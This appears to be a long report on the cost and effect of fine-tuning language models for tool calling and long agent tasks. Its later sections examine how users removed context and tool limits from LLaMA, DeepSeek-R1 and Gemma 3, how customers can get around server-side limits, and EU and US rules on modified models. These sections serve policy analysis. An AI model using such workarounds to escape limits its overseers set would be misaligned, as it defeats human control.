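In supervised fine-tuning for tool use, each example consists of a prompt, which lists some tools and contains a request, and the call that a good model would make. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token t of the correct call, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the tokens that the model gets wrong have the most influence. A model that has read a lot of code needs little help with brackets and quotation marks. Most of what it has to learn is which tool to name, which values to pass, and when to make no call at all.

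Tool-call tokens take slightly more work because they are new to the model. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in the embedding table and, in many models, another in an output table used to score it as the next token. Adding an opening and a closing token to Llama 3 8B means adding two rows of 4,096 parameters to each table, a total of 16,384 in a model with eight billion. The new rows can start as averages of existing ones, and fine-tuning then teaches the model when to use the new tokens. Standard LoRA freezes both tables, so whoever runs the training must make the new rows trainable or spell the markers with existing tokens instead.

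Researchers began to train models to call tools on a large scale in 2023. Toolformer, from Meta, had a model insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. According to Zhang and Zhu (2026) in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Gorilla used 16,450 tasks with 1,645 functions, and ToolLLM used 126,486 tasks with 16,464 web services. FireAct trained on whole tasks instead. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 500 trajectories written by GPT-4 raised its score by 77 percent on questions that take several searches. Tool training has since become a normal part of preparing a model for release, so nearly all experiments from 2025 and 2026 start with models that can already call tools.

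### An hour on one GPU

The GenesisFunc experiment, from May 2026, trained Qwen3-8B to call tools. The team took 1,000 tools from the Berkeley leaderboard and had agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro act out 4,500 conversations between a user and an assistant. A rule-based program and GPT-4o checked the conversations, and people spent about 15 hours correcting doubtful ones. Fine-tuning the model on these conversations with LoRA took about 30 minutes on one A800, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. At the Nebius rate, the fine-tuning costs $1.93.

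The model's score rose from 83.2 to 88.6 on the Berkeley leaderboard, from 55.6 to 64.8 on API-Bank, and from 70.8 to 78.6 on ACEBench. The last two gains are better evidence of a general skill, because the training used the Berkeley leaderboard's tools, though not its questions.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which took about four hours on four A800 GPUs and cost $62. On its own, it did slightly worse than supervised training. When the team first trained the model on simple conversations and used reinforcement learning only for multi-turn ones, the model's ACEBench score on multi-turn conversations rose from 65 to 70.

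These prices exclude the cost of generating the conversations, but the team has published the conversations, so others don't have to pay to generate them again. The data can also be produced without Gemini. When the open-weight Qwen3-32B replaced it, the trained model scored less than one point lower on the Berkeley leaderboard.

Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on its tools so that their descriptions could be left out of the prompt. The descriptions of the 23 tools, which are for managing industrial equipment, normally take up about 2,200 tokens of a 2,400-token prompt. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are rounded to fewer bits. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with 4.5 billion active parameters, on 1,741 examples without the descriptions. Training took 56 minutes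 on one A100 and cost about $3.60.

They then had the model plan which tools to use for 30 new requests. The plans' F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of planned tools that were correct with the share of required tools that were in the plan. The untrained model scored 0 without descriptions and 0.47 with them. The trained model scored 0.64 without descriptions.

The untrained model's score of zero is weak evidence about its ability, because the prompt specified the output format but not the tools' names, which the model had no way to know. The trained model's win over a model that was given the tool descriptions is more informative, though with only 30 test requests it could owe a lot to chance. Using fewer tokens would matter a good deal to an agent with a short window. In a 4,096-token window, the descriptions would take up more than half the space, while the shortened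 prompt takes 128 tokens.

The training also lowered the models' accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions, from 84 to 67 percent for Gemma and from 75 to 46 percent for Qwen3-4B, which was trained the same way. However, a harness can switch the LoRA matrices on for planning and off for everything else, as it can with an extended window.

### Correct format and the right tool

Zhang and Zhu measured format and choice of tool separately. They trained several models with LoRA on 15,790 tasks involving real web services and tested them on 1,750 others, many of which used services not in the training data.

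| Model | Valid format, before | Valid format, after | Choice of tool (F1), before | Choice of tool (F1), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 89.3 | 99.8 | 48.8 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.2 | 78.7 | 25.3 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 19.4 | 79.3 | 3.3 | 56.4 |

The Qwen models already handled format almost perfectly, so nearly all of their improvement was in choosing tools. Part of that improvement probably came from learning the test's conventions. The untrained Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.8 on choice of tool, no better than a model a tenth of its size, which would be odd if the test measured only good judgement. On three other test suites, training raised the precision of the Qwen models' choices by 2 to 26 points.

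The older DeepSeek-Coder models are closer to a model released without tool training, and they struggled with format. Even after training on nearly 16,000 examples, they gave invalid answers about a fifth of the time. The 7B version's two scores after training are almost equal, which suggests that it usually chose the right tool when its answer was valid. Constrained decoding might have fixed many of the invalid answers.

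Skill in one format also doesn't guarantee skill in another. Watt-tool-8B and ToolACE-8B, both trained specifically to call tools, produced valid answers only about 5 percent of the time in a test that required them to write out their reasoning in a JSON field. They gave only the call. Watt-tool-8B still had the highest tool-selection score (88.3) of any open-weight model in the comparison, so it would have been a capable model in a harness written for its own format.

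### A baseline that depends on the test

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) compared three synthetic datasets by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 examples from each. Two were samples from the older collections ToolACE and APIGen. They built the third with a program that had a language model propose several versions of each request and kept those that added the most variety in wording and values. For example, requests for a stock-price tool should cover many companies, not just Apple.

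On the curated part of the Berkeley leaderboard, the untrained model scored 38.3 percent. Training raised this to 77.8 percent with ToolACE, 77.1 with APIGen, and 85.2 with the new dataset. The model trained on APIGen performed very poorly at first, with the settings that had worked for the other two datasets. The team tried a handful of alternatives before finding that a learning rate one fifth as high solved the problem. Someone who tried only the standard settings might have blamed the model or the data, but it is easy to try several settings when a run costs a few dollars.

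Much of the 47-point gain may not reflect a new skill. In the GenesisFunc comparison, the same untrained Llama model averaged 84.0 over four categories of call. In the test by Greenstein and colleagues, it averaged 46.5 before training and 83.8 after, over categories with the same names. Differences in the prompt or the scoring program seem to matter about as much as the training did. The clearest improvement was in requests that no available tool could serve, where the model correctly made no call in 1.3 percent of cases before training and 92.9 percent after.

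After training, hardly any of the models' errors were in formatting. In the category that required several calls to different functions, the scoring program could read every answer from the model trained on the new dataset and 98 to 99 percent of answers from the other two models. The remaining mistakes were mostly wrong values or the wrong number of calls.

### Training on whole tasks

Developers teach the second skill by fine-tuning on trajectories, usually recorded from a stronger model. The loss normally covers only the tokens the stronger model wrote, and the results of its commands serve as context. A trajectory of the invoice job would teach a model how to write each command, to read the file before editing it, and to rerun the tests afterward.

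Collecting trajectories used to require programs with good tests, so that a computer could confirm each repair. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, found a way to do without tests. They pick a random function in a real project and tell a teacher model that there is a certain type of bug related to it, whether or not that is true. The teacher explores the code, changes something, and then writes a description of the change. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change again. The method compares the two sets of changed lines, P₁ and P₂:

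r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced five of them, r is 0.5. The team meant to keep only trajectories with a high r, but with up to 7,400 examples, models trained on second attempts that reproduced none of the first attempt's changes did as well as those trained on attempts that reproduced all of them. Shen and colleagues suggest that even an unsuccessful attempt shows how to search a project and turn an intention into an edit.

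One team trained Qwen3-32B on trajectories from GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, drawn from a collection of about 72,000. With a 32,768-token window, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved rose from 24.4 to 49.5 percent. The best earlier open-source agent had scored 42.2 percent with the same window, and beating it took about 40 GPU-days. The team estimates the cost at $2,000, including data generation. At the Nebius rate it would be $3,696, the same as extending Llama 3 8B's window with NExtLong. The team estimates that matching Devstral Small 2, a commercial open-weight model that scored 50.0 percent, costs about $9,000.

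Training a model on a single project can cost less. About 8,000 trajectories from Django, a widely used web framework, cost $1,300. After training on them, Qwen3-32B solved 52.2 percent of the Django problems in the test, about the same as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, which solved 51.2 percent.

This kind of training is harder with a short window. Most of the trajectories the team generated for its single-project experiments were longer than 32,768 tokens, and few would fit into 4,096. Someone starting with a 4,096-token model would have to lengthen the window first, or record trajectories from a harness that uses compaction. Short windows and missing tool interfaces therefore reinforce each other somewhat, though lengthening the window takes little compute.

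Pi and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained three sizes of Qwen3 for terminal work. They converted about 230,000 existing mathematics, programming and repair prompts into terminal tasks. They also had a language model invent tasks that combine three to five basic skills, such as parsing a file and managing a process. The harness shows the model the screen and provides no specialised tools. The model answers in plain JSON with an analysis, a plan and the keys to press.

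| Model | Correct function calls (Berkeley, curated part) | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before | Terminal-Bench 2.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.6 | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.9 | 3.4 | 27.4 |

All three models started at nearly the same level, but the largest gained more than twice as much as the smallest. This suggests the training drew on abilities that the larger model already had but that did not show in its score before training. After training, the 32B model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters and scored 23.9.

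### Seventy-eight examples

*LIMI* (2025) trained a model on 78 carefully chosen examples, the smallest dataset in this line of work, and reports that the model averaged 57.2 percent on tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing. A comparison model trained on 10,000 examples from another source averaged 40.9 percent.

LIMI started from GLM-4.5, a very large model that its developer had already trained extensively for agent work. Shen and colleagues report that even the smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, solves 50.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems without further training. LIMI's result shows that a few good examples can redirect an agent's existing skills, but not that 78 examples would turn a model without those skills into an agent.

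The same caution applies, less strongly, to SERA and Nvidia's models. Qwen3 could already call tools before either team trained it, and Shen and colleagues chose it over its predecessor partly for that reason. They note that a model can't work as a coding agent if it can't reliably produce valid calls. FireAct's Llama 2 hadn't been trained to call tools beforehand, but FireAct's tasks were much shorter.

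Much of the material for this training is free. Ai2, the institute that developed SERA, published more than 200,000 trajectories along with its code, and Nvidia released its models and most of its data. Expertise is also spreading beyond large companies. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a project on data recipes for agents, has contributors from more than twenty universities, institutes and companies.

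### What reinforcement learning on long tasks needs

A model that imitates a teacher rarely becomes much better than the teacher. To get past this limit, developers use reinforcement learning, which requires an isolated environment for each attempt, a way to check the result, and software that coordinates many attempts with weight updates. Shen and colleagues observe that recent papers on reinforcement learning for coding agents average 12 or more authors, and they estimate that their supervised method matches one such system, SkyRL, at a twenty-sixth of the cost.

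Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed sometimes. In the group method used to train folding agents, the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail, because no attempt earns more than the average. If all tasks were equally hard, this would happen in 76 percent of groups (0.966⁸) at Qwen3-32B's original success rate of 3.4 percent on terminal tasks, and in 8 percent at its rate of 27.4 percent after supervised training. Training first on a teacher's trajectories therefore makes later reinforcement learning much more efficient.

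Training on long attempts also takes a lot of memory to store intermediate results. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this memory use when several answers share one long prompt. It reads the prompt once and keeps only what later tokens need to attend to it. It then processes one answer at a time, computing how the weights should change and discarding that answer's intermediate results before starting the next. After the last answer, it adds up the changes and updates the weights.

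With this method, eight H20s, Nvidia GPUs sold in China, completed a training step for Qwen3.6-27B at 2,097,152 tokens. The step took 11.6 GPU-hours with two answers and 15.1 with eight, or $45 and $58 at the H100 rate. Going from two answers to eight increased peak memory by only 0.2 gigabytes per GPU, to 97.7.

These runs show that the computation fits in memory, not that a model learns anything from it. The team supplied the answers and rewards in advance. The method also leaves out part of the gradient, the quantity that specifies how to change each weight. If z is the stored result of reading the prompt and θ stands for the weights, the full gradient of the loss ℓ is

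∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂z)(∂z/∂θ)

and LongStraw computes only the first term. Training can thus change how the model answers, given what it took from the prompt, but does not account for how the same change would affect its reading. For an agent, there is a further problem. Its earlier commands are part of the long record, so if that record serves as the prompt, the model gets no direct training on them. Only the last stretch of its work counts.

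The team completed only a single training step in a more realistic setup, using the much larger GLM-5.2 on 32 H20 GPUs. The model itself wrote two short answers to a mathematics problem at the end of a two-million-token prompt, and the program rewarded the correct one.

Few people who want a working agent would need a context close to this length. SERA's training passages are 32,768 tokens, one sixty-fourth as long, and a harness that folds or compacts the context also keeps each window short during reinforcement learning.

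### Is competence the expensive part?

These results seem to support a common view among developers that models need little training to learn the format of tool calls and much more to become competent at long tasks. GenesisFunc's supervised training took half a GPU-hour, while SERA took 960 GPU-hours to pass earlier open-source agents. SERA's figure includes generating the data, and its model is four times as large as GenesisFunc's, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Qwen3-32B's two scores at the start of this section also fit this view, since the model could already write calls but still failed nearly every terminal task.

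The money also buys limited competence. SERA's 49.5 percent is well below the 86.0 percent Vals AI reported in September 2026 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a somewhat smaller model. The tests used different harnesses and context windows, but most of the gap probably comes from Alibaba's much larger effort on the newer model. Newer open-weight teachers could narrow the gap, since SERA's teacher, GLM-4.6, solved only 60.8 percent.

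The best evidence against the view is SERA's finding that training on failed attempts works as well as training on successful ones. If the training taught programming, wrong solutions should make the model worse. They apparently don't, so the model must be learning mainly how to work in a loop, and applying programming knowledge it already had. Nvidia's larger models gained more, which fits this explanation. On this reading, competence is expensive, but the original developer has already paid for nearly all of it. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Scaling up from NExtLong's hours, and leaving out attention, gives roughly 11 million H100-hours, or $43 million, for the 32B model. An efficient developer would pay less, but even a tenth of that would be hundreds of times what SERA cost.

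It is also hard to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. Phi-4 Mini did badly with its built-in interface, but got 77.4 percent of the same calls right when Taheri and colleagues gave it ordinary instructions in a separate conversation. Qwen3 may likewise have failed some of the terminal tasks before training because of the JSON that the harness required, rather than because it planned poorly.

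None of these experiments tested a capable 2026 model whose developer had deliberately kept tool use out of its training. Such a model might need more examples than Qwen3 did. But keeping tool use out entirely would be hard, because public text about programming is full of commands followed by their output, and a model needs to learn from that text to write code competently.

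## What happened to models released with these limits, and how rules would count the changes

Several developers have released open-weight models with short context windows or no tool training for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of training on long passages. No developer seems to have withheld a long window or tool training from a strong model to restrain it. But what users did with the released models is a kind of natural experiment in how hard these limits are to remove.

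| Model | Released | Limit | First outside fix | How well it worked | Developer's own fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens, by June 2023 | Stable at about 6,000 tokens, by one user's account | Llama 2 (4,096 tokens), July 2023 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 4,096 tokens | Up to 131,072 tokens, within 2023 | Good at passkeys, poor at harder tests | Llama 3.1 (131,072 tokens), 2024 |
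| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Weak JSON output, no tool use | Prompt templates, within days | Unreliable | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | No tool-call tokens | Prompts from Google itself, the same month | Good at 12B and 27B, poor at 1B | Gemma 4, April 2026 |

### LLaMA and Llama 2

About four months after Meta released LLaMA, the hobbyist kaiokendev published SuperHOT, a fine-tuned version with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The change to the position encoding took one line of code. Chen and colleagues write that they learned of kaiokendev's blog post just before releasing their paper on position interpolation. They add that users on Reddit and GitHub had already found that LoRA seemed to be enough for the fine-tuning.

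The evidence on how well SuperHOT worked is anecdotal. In *NTK Scaling and Llama 2*, SomeOddCodeGuy recalls combining it with NTK-aware scaling and getting stable output at 6,144 tokens, while an ordinary LLaMA with the same scaling went "off the rails" after 4,096. SomeOddCodeGuy also guesses that Llama 2 ended the demand for SuperHOT models, because a model that starts at 4,096 tokens needs much less stretching to reach 8,192.

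Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the context window was doubled and that the team noticed tool use emerging during development. Users soon extended the window further. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* describes a community rewrite of the software that let the 70B model run at 8,192 tokens without running out of memory. It ran at about 8 tokens per second, compared with 10.5 at 4,096. The test measured memory and speed, but not whether the model understood the text. Before the end of the year, YaRN had extended the windows of the 7B and 13B models to 131,072 tokens.

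*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), the paper behind ProLong, reports that methods that extend a window with minimal training fail even the simple needle-in-a-haystack test, which is closely related to passkey retrieval. This fits the RULER scores of the 2023 extensions, which fell to zero at 65,536 tokens. By the time the paper came out, few people had reason to keep improving an extended Llama 2, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 with a long window.

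### DeepSeek-R1 and its missing tools

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 produced worse structured output than existing models and could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. The paper adds that a training environment for both skills is "not hard to build" and that DeepSeek expected to fix the problem in the next version.

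The limit came from the last part of R1's training. Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1* says the model was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is also the base of DeepSeek's chat model V3, through four stages of fine-tuning for reasoning and general use. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company's service had offered function calling since July 2024. It also shows that in May 2024 an update to an older chat model raised the share of readable JSON from 78 to 85 percent in an internal test. Adding regular expressions, which are text patterns matched by ordinary software outside the model, raised the share to 97 percent, a larger gain than the update's.

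Users began trying to get function calling to work with R1 almost immediately. On January 22, *Add function calling and structured outputs support* (jasonkneen, 2025) proposed adding instructions for both features to the model's documentation. In *Tool / Function Calling*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, smcleod reported trying a number of prompt templates without finding a reliable one. Another user had function calling working, and a third pointed out that DeepSeek had just changed the official template.

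Free software for running models supplied some of the missing tool interfaces. llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has a generic tool-call format for any model whose own format it doesn't recognise. But its *function-calling.md* lists support for R1 as work in progress, with the comment that the model "seems reluctant to call any tools?" MFDoom's *deepseek-r1-tool-calling* packages R1 and its smaller relatives with a custom chat template, and has been downloaded 26,500 times. Its page repeats a warning, originally about DeepSeek's chat model, that function calling may produce looped calls or empty answers.

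A readable call also doesn't help if it requests the wrong thing. In a preliminary test, *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) found that R1 often looked up the same information for different problems and skipped tools it needed. But R1 chose tools very accurately with Johnson and colleagues' YES/NO checklist, though on easier tasks. The contrast suggests that R1's tendency to skip tools depended a good deal on how the harness prompted it.

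DeepSeek released its own fix, R1-0528, on May 28, 128 days after the original model. The update supported JSON output and function calling, and scored 53.5 on the airline tasks and 63.9 on the retail tasks of Tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Some users could not reproduce the company's results. According to a thread on the vLLM forum, *Is DeepSeek R1-0528 function call chat template supported BFCL multi turn benchmark?*, the official score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks is 37.0 percent, but users measured as little as 4 to 6 percent, even with the recommended template.

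Further training then made DeepSeek's models much better agents. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found that V3.1, from August 2025, was far better at agent tasks than the original V3, which has the same architecture. V3.1 habitually checked its assumptions and corrected its own errors. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, again without changing its architecture or size, and reported agent scores far above those of the preview version of its larger model, V4-Pro. These gains show how much post-training can add to a fixed architecture, but they came from a well-funded developer, so they don't show that outsiders could add as much cheaply.

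V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, is the closest thing to a recent test of a strong model without tool calls. According to its model card, as reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V3.2*, it is exclusively for deep reasoning and does not support tool calling. But DeepSeek released the ordinary V3.2 at the same time, with the same structure and support for tool calls, so someone who wanted an agent could download that instead.

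### Gemma, from prompts to tool-call tokens

Google released the first two generations of its open-weight Gemma models in February and June 2024, according to Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026). Both had windows of 8,192 tokens and no built-in tool support. In Gemma 3, released in March 2025, Google gave the larger models windows of about 128,000 tokens but still left out tool-call tokens.

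That month, Schmid (2025), in *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example*, showed how to do without them. Schmid describes each tool in the prompt as a Python function and tells the model to write the call in a marked block, much as Lieret and colleagues do with shell commands. Schmid, who works at Google DeepMind, ran no benchmarks. Willison (2025), in *Function calling with Gemma*, notes that Google's official instructions also relied entirely on prompting. The method also works with earlier Gemma models, according to Google's *使用 Gemma 进行 Function Calling(函数调用)*, a Chinese version of those instructions.

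In EduardZl's thread *Chat template doesn't include "tool" role*, a Google employee explained the missing tokens by saying that the company had not recommended a format because it didn't want to bias developers' experiments. Another user objected that prompting was unreliable and posted an example from Gemma 3n, a version for small devices. The prompt had specified an opening and a closing tag, but the model added a slash to the closing one. A harness can easily accept both spellings. The answer also contained only the first of three requested calls, which is harder to repair, though the model might have made the others in later turns.

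Other users had similar complaints. antony66, in *gemma3-tools*, found that every modified version of Gemma 3 sometimes hallucinated when calling tools, and published another based on Schmid's method. *Offline Function Calling* (Kulkarni, 2025), a twelve-week student project with Google DeepMind mentors, was the most systematic test, comparing 25 Gemma variants on 15 aspects of tool use. The 12B and 27B models handled complicated conversations and large sets of tools well, while the 1B and 4B models got worse quickly after three or four calls. Taheri and colleagues also found that performance rose steeply with size, though their 4B model did rather well on single calls.

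Google then trained the interface into its models. In December 2025 (date from Ji, 2026, *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*), it released FunctionGemma, a version of its smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters. According to Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025), function calling had been the most frequent request from developers since that small model came out. On a test of phone commands, such as adding a contact or turning on the flashlight, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 58 to 85 percent. FunctionGemma suits a fixed list of simple actions, but prompting a larger Gemma 3 was still better for an agent meant to do long tasks.

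Gemma 4 came out on April 2, 2026, with context windows of up to 256,000 tokens (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). Its chat format marks each tool call with special tokens, and Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* demonstrates this on a free-tier class of GPU. Google trained all four models to call tools from the start, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0*. Gemma users had therefore worked with prompted tool calls for almost 13 months before the release.

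### Nobody was defending these limits

These histories are poor evidence about a limit that a developer wants to keep. Google's staff published prompts that worked around the missing interface, and DeepSeek announced that it would fix R1. A developer who meant a limit as a safeguard would do neither, and might train the model to resist the obvious workarounds.

The histories also don't show how far outsiders could have gone in removing these limits. Most of the tool-use fixes for R1 and Gemma 3 were prompt templates, written by people who could expect an official solution within a year. Few of them had a reason to spend thousands of dollars on a model that its developer was about to replace. If R1 had been the last open-weight reasoning model, they might have tried much harder. The templates' weak results are therefore little evidence of what fine-tuning on tool calls would have achieved.

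We also can't tell from the early cases how much agency a limit prevented. LLaMA 7B was not much more useful as an agent with 8,192 tokens of context than with 2,048, because it was too weak for long tasks either way. Measuring the effect of the limit itself would require a model that was already capable of such tasks.

### Limits on someone else's server

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a context window much more firmly. The server counts the tokens in each request and rejects or truncates any request over the limit before the model processes it. Customers can't access the position encoding, so they can't rescale it or fine-tune the model unless the provider offers those options.

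The same model can have different limits on different servers. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* specifies a window of 163,840 tokens and at most 32,768 tokens of output, while *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* lists R1-0528 with 64,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. For the original R1, AWS's *DeepSeek-R1* gives a window of 128,000 tokens but an output limit of 8,000. DeepSeek let the model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so Amazon's limit can cut off a long chain of reasoning at about a quarter of that length. Customers can't change Amazon's limit, but anyone with the weights can run the model with a higher one.

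Providers can also withdraw a model. DeepSeek offered V3.2-Speciale through a temporary address that stopped working on December 15, 2025, two weeks after the launch. The weights remained available under the MIT licence, so the shutdown affected only people who relied on DeepSeek's servers.

Even when a provider enforces a limit on its server, the customer still controls the harness. The customer can parse commands from plain text and replace old history with summaries while keeping every request within the limit. To stop this, the provider would have to recognise an agent from its traffic, for instance from a long series of requests that each contain the output of a program, and then slow or close the account. Nobody can do that to a model running on a private machine. If the weights are public, the customer can also move to a provider with looser limits.

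### One third of the original compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a released model can also become a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that, for this to happen, the modification must use more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold, and a modifier who exceeds it has duties only for the modification.

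YaRN's extension of Llama 2 7B, which took 384 A100-hours, gives a sense of the distance. Meta's figures, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b*, put the original training at 184,320 hours on the same type of GPU. The share is

384 / 184,320 = 0.0021, or about 0.2 percent.

One third of the original would be 61,440 hours, 160 times as much as YaRN used.

GPU-hours are only a proxy, because the threshold refers to computation and one GPU may do more of it in an hour than another. An appendix to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives two ways to estimate computation, from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The second can be approximated with the formula used above for NExtLong and PolicyLong, which counts arithmetic operations (FLOP). YaRN's 600 steps covered about 2.5 billion tokens in passages of 65,536 tokens, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion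 tokens, according to Papernotes' *Llama 2*, so the formula gives about 9 × 10²² FLOP for the 7B model. By this measure, YaRN used 0.26 percent of the computation used to train the original model, and the threshold of one third is still about 130 times as much as YaRN used.

Llama 2 7B falls just short of 10²³ FLOP, the amount above which the Commission would normally count a language model as general-purpose, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but the rules would not clearly cover it. The share can be even smaller for larger models. SERA's tool training used 960 GPU-hours, less than 0.01 percent of the 11 million H100-hours estimated above for training Qwen3-32B.

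An earlier draft was stricter for small changes to large models. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. YaRN would also have stayed below that threshold, using about 13 times less compute. The window extension of Apertus 1.5 8B, at very roughly 10²² FLOP, would have crossed it if an outside company had done the work. In the final version, fixed thresholds apply only when the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. The law firm Freshfields gives these thresholds as one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose a systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

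The rule also treats the same change differently depending on who makes it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to outsiders. Anything the original developer does later, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's life cycle, for which the developer is already responsible. DeepSeek's existing duties would therefore cover a model it teaches to use tools, while no one would take on new duties if an outsider made the same change for $2,000.

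### For and against counting compute

A compute threshold is predictable because a company can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and so know whether the rule applies without testing the model or consulting anyone about its dangers. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson made a similar argument for the threshold that defines general-purpose models, saying that companies should find it fairly easy to assess. Setting the threshold high also spares the many people who adapt a model to medical notes or a regional language and lack the resources for much paperwork.

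The drawback is that compute measures the effort put into a change better than its effect. If the 64,000-hour extension in the comparison by Peng and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, it would have passed the threshold, while YaRN, with a window more than twice as long, would have fallen far short. A harness that uses compaction and constrained decoding does not count, because it involves no training.

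The Commission may have kept some discretion to look beyond the one-third threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls one third an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, a change that used little compute but turned a harmless model into a dangerous agent might still make the modifier a provider. The Commission's FAQ suggests less discretion, since it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and names just the one-third threshold. Someone who extends a context window today can probably rely on that threshold.

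### For and against judging what a model can do

Other rules are based on capability. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models should consider a model's "affordances", including its access to tools, as a possible source of systemic risk. A missing tool interface would be relevant to that assessment, but so would the ease of adding one. The duty falls on the original developer before release, when it can still change or withhold the weights.

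The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, which Congress has not passed, would go further than the EU threshold. Their summary defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. None of the models in this section comes near that definition. But if a developer built a system that met it and released it with a 4,096-token window, the ban would still apply as long as others could easily lengthen the window. Under the EU threshold, the size of a later change determines whether the modifier becomes responsible, whereas this clause would hold the developer responsible for changes that nobody has made yet.

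A capability test is attractive because it covers changes that take little compute. A developer could not avoid it with a setting in a configuration file, and regulators would not have to guess how much compute a dangerous modification takes. They could also use the test to identify a limit that really did take a lot of compute to remove, which would give developers a reason to invent one.

However, capabilities are hard to measure consistently. DeepSeek and some of its users got very different tool-use scores from the same R1-0528 weights. A legal definition would need to specify the harness, the prompts and how much fine-tuning the tester should try. The bill's summary doesn't define "easily", so it is unclear whether $2,000 of training would count as easy. Developers would want to know, because the bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the ban.

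How hard a limit is to remove can also change after a model's release. A careful examiner in February 2023 would probably have judged LLaMA's context window hard to extend, but by the end of June position interpolation had made it easy. Meta had not changed the model, and it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.
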